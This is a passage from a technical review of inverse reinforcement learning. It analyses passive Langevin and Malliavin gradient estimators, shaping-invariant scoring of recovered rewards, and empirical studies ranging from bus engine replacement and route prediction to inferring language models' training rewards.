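We still have to calculate S(u). The weight at time t depends on the run's future, but it is the product of a random number Γ = exp(∫ L″(X_r)dr), with the integral taken over the whole run up to s, and a factor v_t that depends only on the past. We can therefore use the rule for S(Γv), which involves S(v) and D_tΓ. The observer can calculate S(v) from the record, since the shocks are dW = (dX + L′(X)dt)/√2. But D_tΓ contains the third derivative L‴, which the observer doesn't have.

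Krishnamurthy and Snow avoid the third derivative with Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy paths. For this agent it gives dL′(X) = L″(X)dX + L‴(X)dt, where the last term is there because noisy steps have a squared size that doesn't vanish. Therefore

L‴(X)dt = dL′(X) − L″(X)dX.

Everything on the right is in the record, and substituting it gives

D_tΓ = √2 Γ ∫ exp(−∫ L″(X_q)dq)[dL′(X_r) − L″(X_r)dX_r],

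where the outer integral runs over r from t to s and the inner one over q from t to r.

The weights have to stop at time s. Krishnamurthy and Snow's formulas sometimes extend them to the end of the run, which only adds noise here because L′(X_s) doesn't depend on later shocks. Extending them can matter more in other problems. *Malliavin Calculus with Weak Derivatives for Counterfactual Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2025) considers a process that is disturbed by noise and steadily pulled back to zero, and computes the average of X² at time 1 given that X was zero at time 0.5. The printed formula gives the shocks after 0.5 a weight of 1 but leaves them out of the correction term. With the pull and the noise both set to 1, it would converge to 0.62, but the right answer is 0.32.

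The full algorithm works as follows:

1. The observer picks a starting point α, an evaluation time s and a small step size η.
2. It watches N runs of the agent and records X, L′(X) and L″(X) along each one.
3. For each run it calculates S(u) and the two quantities inside the averages.
4. It averages each quantity over the runs and divides, which gives an estimate of L′(α).
5. It moves α by one Langevin step of size η, using this estimate instead of a kernel's.
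6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, discards the early values of α and reads the loss from a histogram of the rest, as before.

As with the multi-kernel algorithm, the observer doesn't need to know where the agent restarts. It could also reuse the same runs for every α, because α affects only the step, not S(u), but it would then repeat the same sampling errors whenever α returns to an earlier value. Krishnamurthy and Snow prove that the histogram converges to the right distribution as the numbers of runs and moves grow and η shrinks, provided the loss rises fast enough at extreme values. Their proof doesn't give a convergence rate for the whole procedure.

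### How many runs the ratio needs

Krishnamurthy and Snow emphasise that the error of the gradient estimate falls as n^(−1/2), like that of any ordinary average. This rate does not determine how large the error is for a given n, which a simple case illustrates. Suppose the loss is flat and the agent starts at 0, so that at time 1 it is at X = √2 W₁. The weight is 1/√2, S(u) is W₁/√2, and the denominator is the average of 1{X > α}W₁/√2. Its exact value is the density at α of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2.

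The table gives calculated errors for 5,000 runs, as percentages of the true density. They concern the denominator only.

| Estimate of the density | α = −4 | α = 0 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 191% | 2.1% | 29% |
| Step with an exponential localiser | 28% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 0.2 | 24%, plus 7% bias | 3%, plus 1% bias | 24%, plus 7% bias |

Four times as many runs would halve every figure in the first two rows, so the claimed rate holds. But the error is still large where the agent seldom goes. Only about 12 of the 5,000 runs end above 4, and the whole estimate comes from them. The step needs roughly 45,000 runs to do better than a kernel with the best bandwidth at α = 4, compared with about 400 at α = 0.

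The problem at −4 is different. Almost every run ends above −4, so large positive and negative values of S(u) must cancel to leave a density of 0.005. With an error of 191%, the estimated density has about a 30% chance of being negative, and dividing by a negative estimate would reverse the sign of the gradient. Because S(u) averages zero over all runs, the observer can use the reversed step −1{X < α} instead, which reduces the error at −4 to 29%.

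Bouchard, Ekeland and Touzi (2004) generalise this correction in *On the Malliavin approach to Monte Carlo approximation of conditional expectations* by subtracting a constant c from the step. Turning the step round corresponds to c = 1. At α = 0 the best choice is c = ½, which cuts the error from 2.1% to 1.1%.

They also study localising functions, which reduce the influence of runs that end far from α. The observer multiplies G by a function that equals 1 when X = α and falls away as X moves above it. The spike is zero everywhere except at α, so this leaves the conditional average unchanged. Unlike a kernel, a localising function therefore adds no bias, however fast it falls. With exp(−η(X − α)), where η is now the rate of decline, the denominator becomes

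E[1{X > α} exp(−η(X − α))(S(u) + η)].

Bouchard and colleagues prove that in one dimension this exponential form gives the smallest variance summed over all α. For the density, the best η is the square root of E[S(u)²], or about 0.71 in the example. The localiser makes the estimate at −4 usable by removing the distant runs whose contributions had to cancel. It doesn't help at 4, because the few runs above 4 are already close to it. In several dimensions the best localiser is generally not a product of exponentials, but the best such product is much easier to find. *Conditional Expectation expression in mean-field SDEs and its applications* (2026) adds that the best localiser for the numerator differs from the best one for the denominator.

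Bouchard and colleagues tested localisation on three correlated asset prices. Using 20,000 simulated paths, they estimated the density at a central point, where the true value was 2.33. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.35 without localisation and 0.04 with it. Subtracting a constant from the step reduced the standard deviation only to 0.27. Localisation improved estimates of conditional averages even more. At one point where the true value was 17.99, it reduced the standard deviation with 50,000 paths from 624 to 0.78. An unlocalised ratio can therefore be useless even with a lot of data, probably because its denominator sometimes comes close to zero.

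Errors in the numerator and denominator can also cancel. If the gradient were the same everywhere, L″ would be zero, the numerator would be that gradient times the denominator, and the ratio would be exact. The density errors in the table therefore show roughly where the method is inaccurate, but they don't predict the error in the gradient.

The variance of S(u) also depends on the evaluation time s. Suppose L″ is 1 everywhere. The reciprocal weight is then largest for noise from long before s, which has almost no effect on X_s, so the variance rises from 1.6 for s = 1 to 220 for s = 5. Krishnamurthy and Snow give another weight, D_tX_s divided by the integral of its square, which is largest for the noise that affects X_s most. With it, the variance is about 1.2 for s = 1 and 1.0 for s = 5. This weight is harder to calculate when L″ varies, so their algorithm uses the reciprocal one, and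 the observer should keep s small.

### What the observer has to see

The formulas assume that the agent's noise is Gaussian and that the observer knows its size. If the noise in the flat example were 10% larger than the observer thought, the observer would estimate the average of X given X = 0 as 0.34 instead of 0, and more runs would not correct the error. An observer with a finely recorded path can measure the noise from the path's jitter, so it should be able to avoid this mistake. But in many learning agents, the randomness comes from estimating the gradient on limited data rather than from added noise, and it may not be Gaussian or equally strong everywhere.

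The observer also needs exact first and second derivatives of the loss along every run. An agent that takes gradient steps doesn't need to compute second derivatives, so its updates don't contain them. The observer would have to estimate them by dividing small changes in the gradient by small changes in position, which magnifies any noise.

With such good data and a single parameter, a much simpler method works without averaging over runs. A continuous path that starts below α and ends above it must pass through α, and the observer can read L′(α) from the record at that moment. The event X_s = α has zero probability only because the observer fixed the time s in advance. If the record has gaps, the observer can interpolate. For example, the new commuter's slope is 1.625 at θ = 0 and 1.615 at θ = 0.16. Linear interpolation gives 1.620 at the midpoint, where the true slope is 1.622.

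Any advantage of the method must therefore come where interpolation fails, with noisy gradients or several parameters. In two or more dimensions, a noisy path has zero probability of ever passing through a chosen point. Bouchard and colleagues handle d dimensions with a product of d step functions, one per coordinate, and a Skorohod integral repeated d times. The convergence rate is still n^(−1/2). The table shows how many runs it would take to estimate the joint density at the centre within 10% for ten independent copies of the flat example. These are again calculations for the density alone.

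| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel with the best bandwidth | about 6 billion |
| Steps | 9.4 million |
| Steps with exponential localisers | 180,000 |
| Steps, each with ½ subtracted | 9,000 |

The plain steps use only the one run in 1,024 that ends above the centre in all ten coordinates. Subtracting ½ from each step makes all the other runs usable too. This is a much stronger argument for the method than the one-dimensional results, but each extra coordinate still multiplies the number of runs needed by about 3.1 with plain steps and by 1.6 with the best version. At a point one standard deviation from the centre in every coordinate, the method needs about 130 million runs even with the best constants subtracted from the steps.

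The weights are also trivial in the flat example, but they would not be for a real loss. With 124 parameters, L″ becomes a matrix with 7,750 different entries, and the observer needs all of them at every moment. When there are several parameters, the trick with Itô's formula gives only certain sums of third derivatives, but the weights depend on the individual derivatives. Repeating the Skorohod integral introduces derivatives of even higher order. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that the faster rate requires approximating these quantities. Krishnamurthy and Snow derive their explicit formulas for one parameter and refer to earlier work for the rest, so nobody has yet shown that an observer could apply the method to an agent with many parameters.

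### Fitting a model of the agent

An observer may have a model of the agent that it can simulate, with a parameter θ to adjust. It might want the model's runs to resemble the recorded ones under some condition, such as being at a given point halfway through. To adjust θ it needs the derivative of a conditional average with respect to θ. In two companion papers, Krishnamurthy and Snow write the conditional average as a ratio E₁/E₂, as above, and differentiate it with the quotient rule:

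(E₂∇E₁ − E₁∇E₂)/E₂².

Their financial example is an option on a share whose price is exactly at some stressed level halfway to the expiry date T. They want to know how the option's value under that condition responds to the share's volatility θ. In this example, the Skorohod integral is 2W/(θT), where W is the value of the Brownian motion at the halfway point.

The observer must still estimate ∇E₁ and ∇E₂, which are derivatives of ordinary averages. Reinforcement learning usually does this with the score function, the derivative of the log-probability of the path. The observer multiplies each path's loss by its score and averages the products. The score is a sum with one term per step, so its variance grows in proportion to the length of the path.

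The weak-derivative method compares two paths instead. Raising θ makes some next positions more likely and others less likely, and these changes in probability must sum to zero. The derivative of the transition probability is therefore c(ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are probability distributions and c is a number. At one step, the observer splits the simulation into two branches and draws the next position from ρ⁺ in one and from ρ⁻ in the other. Both branches use the same noise afterwards. The estimate is c times the difference between their losses. If the influence of past positions tends to fade, the branches soon come together and the rest of the path adds almost nothing to the variance.

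The 2025 version assumes that the process starts in its long-run distribution. The 2026 version allows any start. It randomly picks which step to split and divides the result by the probability of picking that step, so that on average the estimate includes every step's contribution. In both papers' simulations, the variance of the score-function estimate grew linearly with path length, while that of the weak-derivative estimate stayed level.

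A short calculation shows when to expect this. Let X follow dX = (θ − X)dt + dW with θ = 1, and let the loss be the average of X over a path of length T. The derivative of this loss with respect to θ is close to 1.

| Variance of a single-path estimate | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 102 | 1,002 |
| Score function, after subtracting the mean loss | 2 | 2 |
| Weak derivative, splitting at a random step | 0.27 | 0.27 |

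Subtracting the mean loss is a standard refinement, and here it removes the growth. The weak derivative is still better, but by a factor of about seven rather than hundreds or thousands. Its variance can also grow with T. If the loss is the final value of X instead of its average, splitting at a uniformly random step gives a variance of about 0.64T. Most early splits have no effect by the end, so the estimate depends mostly on the few late ones. Splitting mostly near the end would fix this.

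Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad wrote *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* in 2004 and posted it in 2011 because researchers were still using score functions for online learning. They add that score functions "work extremely well" when the agent can generate a new, independent trajectory for each update. *Policy Gradient using Weak Derivatives for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers runs of random length and finds that weak derivatives have a smaller maximum expected variance than score functions. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) rejects weak derivatives because they require a separate computation for each parameter. A model with 124 parameters would need 124 pairs of branches, whereas one path gives the score for all of them.

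A passive observer can branch a simulation into copies but cannot do this to the agent itself. For processes with finitely many states, Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad take the branches from the recorded behaviour instead. When the method needs a branch that starts with a different action, they wait until the recorded process takes that action in the same state, and use what follows as the branch. This requires neither a simulator nor the transition probabilities. In a test with two states and three actions, estimates from 1,000-step records, averaged over 100 batches, were within 3% of the true values for all four gradients. But the wait is long if the action is rare, and with continuous states the process may never return to exactly the same state.

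## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The convergence proofs for the Langevin and Malliavin methods apply in the limit where the observer's steps shrink to zero and the record never ends. A simulation measures a method's error against the known reward for one step size and one finite record. Researchers usually build the simulated agent to satisfy the method's assumptions, so a simulation can show that a method fails even when those assumptions hold, but a success is weak evidence that the method works for other agents.

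### How to score a recovered reward

Comparing a recovered reward with the true one entry by entry can be badly misleading. Suppose a perfectly rational agent starts in A in the two-state environment with γ = 0.9. Staying in A forever is worth 0.88/(1 − 0.9) = 8.8, and moving to B and staying there is worth 9, so the agent should move. Two observers recover the rewards in the lower rows.

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
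|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0.88 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Slightly wrong reward | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The shaped reward adds potential shaping to the true reward, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. It differs from the true reward by as much as 10 but still leads to the right plan. The other reward differs by only 0.04, but an agent that followed it would stay in A.

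One fairer score is the shortfall, the true reward an agent loses by planning with the recovered reward. Another is a distance that ignores shaping. One such distance compares Q(s,a) − V(s) for the true and recovered rewards under a reference policy, such as taking each action equally often. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q and V, so it cancels. The differences for each reward form a vector, and the distance is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180°. Doubling a reward does not change the angle. The distance runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), as in Skalse and Abate's theorem on discount factors.

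The next table gives both scores, first for the original environment and then with the way out of A blocked.

| Recovered reward | Shortfall | Distance | Shortfall, A blocked | Distance, A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 0.92 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.012 |

In the original environment, the shaped reward scores perfectly on both measures. With A blocked, it still gives 9 for every failed attempt to switch, so an agent that follows it keeps trying and gets no true reward. The distance reflects this only if it is computed with the new transition probabilities. Ignoring shaping is right for a reward that will stay in one environment, but a reward meant for other environments needs to be tested in at least one of them.

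Few simulations of finished experts include such a test. Rolland and colleagues included one by changing the wind in their grids. Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 grids, instead used the inferred reward to score the policy that is best under the true reward. Their measure is also unaffected by shaping, but an inferred reward of zero would get a perfect score, so the measure is informative only because their method has a separate rule for avoiding such rewards.

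### The passive Langevin method with two parameters

The Langevin method recovers J, the total reward of each policy, so shaping does not affect its score. Krishnamurthy and Yin tested it on three problems. In the first, the agents try to explain a stream of numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one centred at θ₁ and the other at θ₁ + θ₂. The true centres are 0 and 1. Setting (θ₁, θ₂) to (0, 1) or (1, −1) gives the same two centres with the curves swapped, so J has two peaks of almost equal height.

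In the simulation, 100,000 agents started at random points from a standard normal distribution and took 100 gradient steps each. The observer used these 10 million gradients with a kernel of bandwidth 0.1. The benchmark was ordinary Langevin dynamics, which uses the gradient at its own position every time, so the comparison isolates the effect of being passive. The variational distance between the two methods' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, was 0.0122 for the first parameter and 0.0202 for the second over 100 runs. The multi-kernel version produced very similar plots.

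These distances are small, perhaps too small for single runs. At the published settings, the noise moves the observer's point α by about 0.002 per step in each direction. The peaks are 2.2 apart, so α needs roughly a million steps to wander from one to the other. In 10 million steps it would cross perhaps ten times, which is too few to estimate the share of time at each peak to within 2%. The figures probably come from all 100 runs pooled.

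The distances also compare one parameter at a time, so a sampler with peaks at (0, −1) and (1, 1) would get each parameter's distribution nearly right even though both peaks were in the wrong place. The plots show that this did not happen. A good match between distributions also does not guarantee a good estimate of J. If a region should contain 1% of the points but contains 3%, the distance rises by only 0.02, but with β = 1 the estimate of J there is too high by log 3, or about 1.1.

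The problem was also easy for a passive observer, because both peaks lie close to where the agents start. If the agents stay near their starting points, about 18,000 of the gradients come from within 0.1 of the peak at (1, −1), but only about six come from within 0.1 of (3, 3), so a peak there would have been a much harder test.

### A classifier with 124 parameters

The second problem is a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs. The agents fit 124 weights to a benchmark set of 32,561 records. A Laplace prior pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength, so the pull depends only on the weight's sign.

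Krishnamurthy and Yin compared the multi-kernel version, using pools of 100 gradients and a bandwidth of 0.1, with the active observer, who can ask for gradients close to α. For each of the 124 weights, they measured how far each method's distribution was from that of ordinary Langevin dynamics. The passive and active versions did about equally well. A naive version without a kernel, which treated every gradient as if it came from α, did very poorly.

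The close match is surprising. The pools are supposed to contain points from a standard normal distribution in 124 dimensions. If α is a typical point under the prior, the nearest of 100 such points is about 17 away, and with a bandwidth of 0.1 that point gets nearly all the weight. Its coordinates match α's in sign only about 56% of the time. The estimated pull towards zero should then average about a ninth of its true strength, and α should spread much too widely. Perhaps the real pools contained closer points, or the runs were too short for the spread to show. The paper includes the code, so someone could check these explanations by varying the pool size, bandwidth and run length. Until then, this test is weak evidence that the method works with many parameters.

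In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and Yin ran many observers in parallel on the same gradients, so that one of them might happen to be near each point the agents visited. In high dimensions this hardly helped unless the number of observers was of the order of 2^N for N parameters, which is about 2 × 10³⁷ for 124 parameters.

### An agent with a constraint

The third problem is a Markov decision process with two states and two actions. The agent wants a high average reward, but each action also has a cost, and the average cost B must not exceed 1. The agents enforce this with a penalty, so they maximise

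R = J − 100,000 (B − 1)².

Here J is the average reward per step. Each policy has two parameters, the probabilities of taking the first action in each of the two states. The observer took 100,000 steps with pools of 50 gradients. Krishnamurthy and Yin plotted the logarithm of how often it visited each policy and found the same C-shaped ridge as in a plot of R. They judged the match by eye and gave no error figure.

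The ridge is the set of policies for which B is close to 1. The published transition probabilities and rewards imply that J varies only from about 23 to 35 along the ridge, whereas the penalty exceeds 7,000 for some policies. The match therefore shows mainly that the observer located the constraint. Comparing heights along the ridge would better test whether the observer recovered the reward. The best policy is at one end of the ridge, where the agent always takes the second action in the first state and takes the first action about 27% of the time in the second state.

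Even perfect heights would not give the observer the reward for each action. Snow and Krishnamurthy write that the observer can recover each action's cost, up to scale, from the total J, the transition probabilities and any penalty on the parameters, but the shaping argument shows that these are not enough. In the first table above, the true and shaped rewards give every policy that starts in A the same total, because Φ(A) is zero. A simulation that scored only J would give either reward a perfect score, and the error would appear only when somebody blocked the way out of A.

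### The Malliavin method with one parameter

Krishnamurthy and Snow tested the Malliavin method in 2026 on an agent with one parameter and the hidden loss L(x) = x⁴/4 + x²/2. They simulated 5,000 runs and evaluated each at time s = 0.8. They then estimated the gradient, whose true value is x³ + x, at points between −1 and 1. The estimates followed the true curve closely, with a slight bias that Krishnamurthy and Snow attributed to dividing one average by another.

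They then used the gradient estimates to move α for 2,000 steps and discarded the first 300. Most of the estimates were close, with occasional outliers. The histogram closely matched the correct Gibbs distribution, and its logarithm closely matched the loss. They showed these matches in plots but gave no numerical error. The loss has a single valley, so the test does not show whether α would spend the right share of time in each valley if there were two.

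A calculation for a simpler loss suggests where the outliers come from. Suppose the loss is x²/2, so the gradient at α is α, and every run starts at 0. The table gives the typical error with 5,000 runs and s = 0.8. The last row is for an observer who looks up the recorded gradient nearest to α.

| α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malliavin ratio | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
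| Nearest recorded gradient | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

The Malliavin errors are much larger on the left, as in the earlier density example. Reversing the step for negative α would make them the same as those on the right. In the actual test, α should be below −1 about 7.5% of the time, outside the range in which Krishnamurthy and Snow checked the gradient beforehand, so I would expect a few wild estimates.

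The last row is a more serious problem for the test. When exact gradients are available along every run, looking up the nearest one is far more accurate, so the test confirms that the formulas work but doesn't show that anyone would need them.

The paper argues that kernels converge slowly but does not test one for comparison. Neither does the 2026 companion paper, in which Krishnamurthy and Snow value an option on a stressed share. Their estimate of the option's value converged at the expected n^(−1/2) rate. This problem can also be solved more easily, because the payoff depends only on the final price. One can start the share at the stressed level with half the time left and use the standard Black–Scholes formula. The known answer makes the problem a good check on the method, but again the method is not needed to solve it. The paper's other comparison, between weak derivatives and score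 functions, concerns the next stage of the calculation and is not relevant to kernels.

### Assumptions the simulated agents obeyed

In all these Langevin and Malliavin tests, the observer sees the agent's parameters exactly. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that an observer who sees only behaviour could estimate each policy from its trajectories and subtract successive estimates, because the errors average out, though this may happen very slowly. In the two-parameter test, the agents' step size was 0.001, so an error of 0.01 in each of two successive estimates would become an error of about 14 in the gradient.

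The agents also follow the gradient by the rule that the observer assumes. None of them uses momentum, rescales its steps, or changes its learning rate without the observer's knowledge. When the agent adds its own Gaussian noise of known size, as in the Malliavin test, its movements no longer reveal its gradients, and the simulation gives the gradients directly to the observer.

The agents restart independently, from a distribution that covers the region of interest. No test uses a single agent that learns once and then settles, like the new commuter. The objective also stays fixed in every test, although Krishnamurthy and Yin proved that their method can track an objective that jumps. No agent tries to mislead the observer, as an adversary's sensor might well do.

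Ramponi and colleagues tested their least-squares method on a gridworld and on simulated robots in the physics program MuJoCo, and compared it with an earlier method for inferring rewards from watching a learner. These agents are closer to the ones people train in practice. The method still needs a list of features, and in a simulation the researchers know which features the reward contains. If they left one out, the error in the remaining weights would show how much the method depends on that list.

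## Rewards inferred from records of real behaviour

When the true reward is unknown, researchers can test whether an inferred reward predicts choices left out of the fit, whether it predicts behaviour after circumstances change, and whether it agrees with independent evidence such as an invoice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews studies of how people travel and finds only limited evidence from interventions, such as a new toll or a closed road. Most of the support for inferred rewards comes from predicting choices left out of the fit.

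### What held-out prediction can check

The probability that a model gives to a record depends on the reward only through the policy. Rewards with the same choice probabilities therefore have the same likelihood, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Such rewards also make the same predictions for choices the researchers held back. In the two-state example, the flat reward and the deposit reward both give every held-out choice a probability of one half, so held-out data cannot distinguish them. Held-out data can still reveal a reward that fits chance features of the record, or a wrong account of how people make mistakes.

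An observer can compare policies without identifying the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, with rewards measured in units of λ. This is because log π(a|s) differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount. The observer must know the discount factor, and the result holds only if the transition probabilities stay the same. Under these conditions, debiased estimators can give a confidence interval for the difference.

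### When to replace a bus engine

John Rust's 1987 study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used the maintenance records of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month the maintenance manager, Harold Zurcher, decided whether to replace each bus's engine. The main estimates cover 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions, of which about 60 were replacements. Rust had no influence over these decisions. The data varied because the buses accumulated mileage at different rates, so Zurcher made decisions about engines of many different ages.

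In the model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement. The cost of running an engine rises with mileage, and replacing it has a fixed cost. Random shocks stand for what Zurcher knew but the records omit, such as an odd noise from an engine. Rawat and Rust explain that these shocks have a Gumbel distribution and that the model assumes this month's shock has no effect on next month's mileage or shocks. A faulty engine that Zurcher kept running for half a year would violate this assumption.

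Rust fixed the discount factor at 0.9999 per month instead of estimating it, and compared the result with the one for a manager who ignores the future. The estimates below assume that running costs rise linearly, and the costs are in units of the random shocks.

| | Discount factor 0.9999 | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a replacement | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 | 0.0703 |
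| Log-likelihood of the record | −6,055 | −6,062 |

The record is about 600 times as probable under the patient manager, but this is strong evidence that Zurcher planned ahead only if running costs rise in a straight line with mileage, as Rust assumed. If Rust had let running costs vary freely with mileage, either discount factor could have reproduced any pattern of replacements exactly, because the identification theorem holds for every discount factor. Zurcher hardly ever replaced an engine at low mileage, so the record has little data to test the straight-line assumption there.

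If a new engine cost $8,000, the patient manager's monthly running costs would rise by about $2 for every 5,000 miles, and the short-sighted manager's by about $77. Independent evidence from maintenance bills could show which figure is closer to the truth, although Zurcher may also have counted costs that don't appear on any bill, such as passengers' annoyance when a bus breaks down.

### Predicting routes

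Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy inference in 2008 on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which they divided into about 13,000 trips. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The researchers only observed the drivers doing their jobs, and the trips varied because passengers asked for different destinations.

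In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to the world's road network, with 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips, split by date within a two-week period. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. For driving worldwide, the fastest route was correct 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the inferred reward raised it to 49.6%.

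They compared several forms of reward in nine cities. Log loss is the average negative log-probability of the route taken, so lower is better.

| Reward | Routes matched exactly | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | – |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 3.9 |
| Separate number for each link in the network | 49.3% | 26.7 |
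| Separate numbers plus a neural network | 50.3% | 2.9 |

Used alone, the separate numbers scored well on exact matches because they often put the right route first, but they gave very low probabilities to many of the routes that people took. Exact matches are a sensible measure for a navigation app, which needs only the best route, but an observer who wants to know how strongly drivers prefer one road to another also needs the probabilities.

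Much of the improvement in matching came from giving each link its own reward value, and those values need not describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted model had a large positive reward on the gated stretch. This corrected the prediction, but the reward compensated for the map error and didn't reflect a preference for that stretch. The map was part of the observer's description of the environment, which the identification proofs assume is correct.

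The observation was also less passive than in Pittsburgh, because the trips came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them were probably following its directions. A driver who follows the app's directions reveals little about which road they would have chosen alone. Testing on held-out trips from other days does not detect this problem, because those drivers had directions too.

The ambiguity from potential shaping does less harm here than in the two-state example. Suppose the observer subtracts 5 from the reward for every road into a district and adds 5 for every road out. A trip through the district has the same total as before, and every route from outside to a destination inside it loses 5. With no discounting, such changes never alter the ranking of routes between two fixed points, even if a road closes. Observing trips to every possible destination therefore wouldn't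 resolve the ambiguity, but a route planner doesn't need to resolve it.

Predicting where people will go does require resolving it, because the change makes every destination in the district less attractive. Tran and colleagues warn that a model adequate for routes may fail for destinations and daily activities. They describe recent studies that infer rewards from phone traces and travel surveys, including one of residents' daily schedules in Singapore. These studies show that the methods can predict and represent schedules, but not that the rewards would still hold after a major change in people's households or access to transport. An apparent preference for staying at home, for example, may reflect a lack of childcare.

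Evidence about transfer is weak even for routes. When Barnes and colleagues used a reward learned in one region to predict trips in another, accuracy fell. They interpret this as a sign of local preferences, though local map errors could have the same effect. A real toll or closure would be a better test, but it would also change the traffic, so the observer would need a model of congestion as well as a reward.

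### Whether any utility function fits

All of these studies assume that the person is maximising something. In economics, revealed-preference tests check that assumption first. Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee. One week tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and the shopper buys four teas and one coffee for $9. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one tea and four coffees, again for $9. Each week, the other week's purchase would have cost only $6. If the shopper always prefers more to less, the first choice implies that they prefer four teas and one coffee to one tea and four coffees, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function can explain both.

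Krishnamurthy presents the general version of this test, which is due to the economist Sydney Afriat. Let αₖ be the prices at observation k and βₖ the quantities bought. Some utility function that increases with every quantity explains the whole record exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ for which

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) for every pair of observations k and s.

Here φₖ is the utility of purchase k and λₖ is roughly the value of an extra dollar at that time (not the randomness λ of a soft-optimal expert). A linear program can check whether all the inequalities can be satisfied together. If they can, the smallest value of φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ) over all observations k is a utility function of β that fits the data.

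Many utility functions fit the same record of a shopper's purchases. If one fits, so does any other that ranks the options in the same order. The record therefore shows how the shopper ranks some purchases, but not how much better one is than another. The assumption that more is better is also needed, because without it a constant utility function would fit any record.

Purchases can fail Afriat's test. In a single environment, by contrast, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so a flexible reward that fits well is no evidence that the agent has a goal. Afriat's test works only because prices change, just as a second environment lets an observer check whether two experts share a reward. Some price changes would not help. If every price had doubled, for example, no purchases could have failed the test.

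Krishnamurthy's main application is the drone that probes a hostile radar. The drone's manoeuvres act as prices, and the radar's settings, such as its waveform and how often it looks at a target, act as purchases. The drone's operator tests whether the settings are consistent with maximising some utility under a constraint. If they are, the utility functions that fit can help predict the radar's next response. The operator can also choose manoeuvres that make the test's errors less likely, so this observer is not passive. An economist reading old till receipts can use the same test passively, but has to rely on whatever price changes the shops happened to make.

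### Language models with a known training reward

Language models allow a direct check that is impossible with people. Developers often train a model to score highly on a reward model, a program that rates responses, while keeping it close to the model they started from. If x is a prompt, y a response, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one, ideal training gives

R(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

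where λ is the strength of the pull towards the starting model and c(x) can be any number for each prompt. This is the ambiguity in Cao and colleagues' theorem again, with prompts as states. The model doesn't choose its prompts, so c(x) is mostly as harmless as the commuter's dislike of rain.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an observer could recover R from responses alone. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. The observer then saw one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learned a reward that picked out the trained model's response. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which contradicts these results.) The two rewards ranked a pair of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time.

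They also trained the starting model again on each inferred reward. GPT-4 judged the new model's responses better than the original trained model's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean it preferred each equally often. In a comparison of methods, the starting model won only 18% of the time, and a model that imitated the trained one won 38.5%. This is good evidence that the inferred reward reproduces the effect of training from the same starting point, but it doesn't show whether the reward would work in other settings.

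This observer does much more than watch. It chooses the prompts, draws as many responses as it likes, and has a copy of the agent that predates the reward. No such copy exists for human subjects such as taxi drivers.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked with two much smaller models they had trained to avoid toxic language. They saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards distinguished toxic from harmless sentences about equally well, but some gave harmless sentences high scores and others gave toxic sentences very low scores. All eight came from the same language model, trained on one known reward, so their differences show what the fitting procedure left undetermined. The evidence doesn't support the paper's suggestion that each reflects a different human preference.

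Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure that uncertainty. They inferred a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updated it over five rounds of data. The distribution narrowed each round, which they took as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. More data should reduce sampling error, but not the ambiguity described in the identification proofs. Their approximation can hide that ambiguity because it treats the weights as independent.

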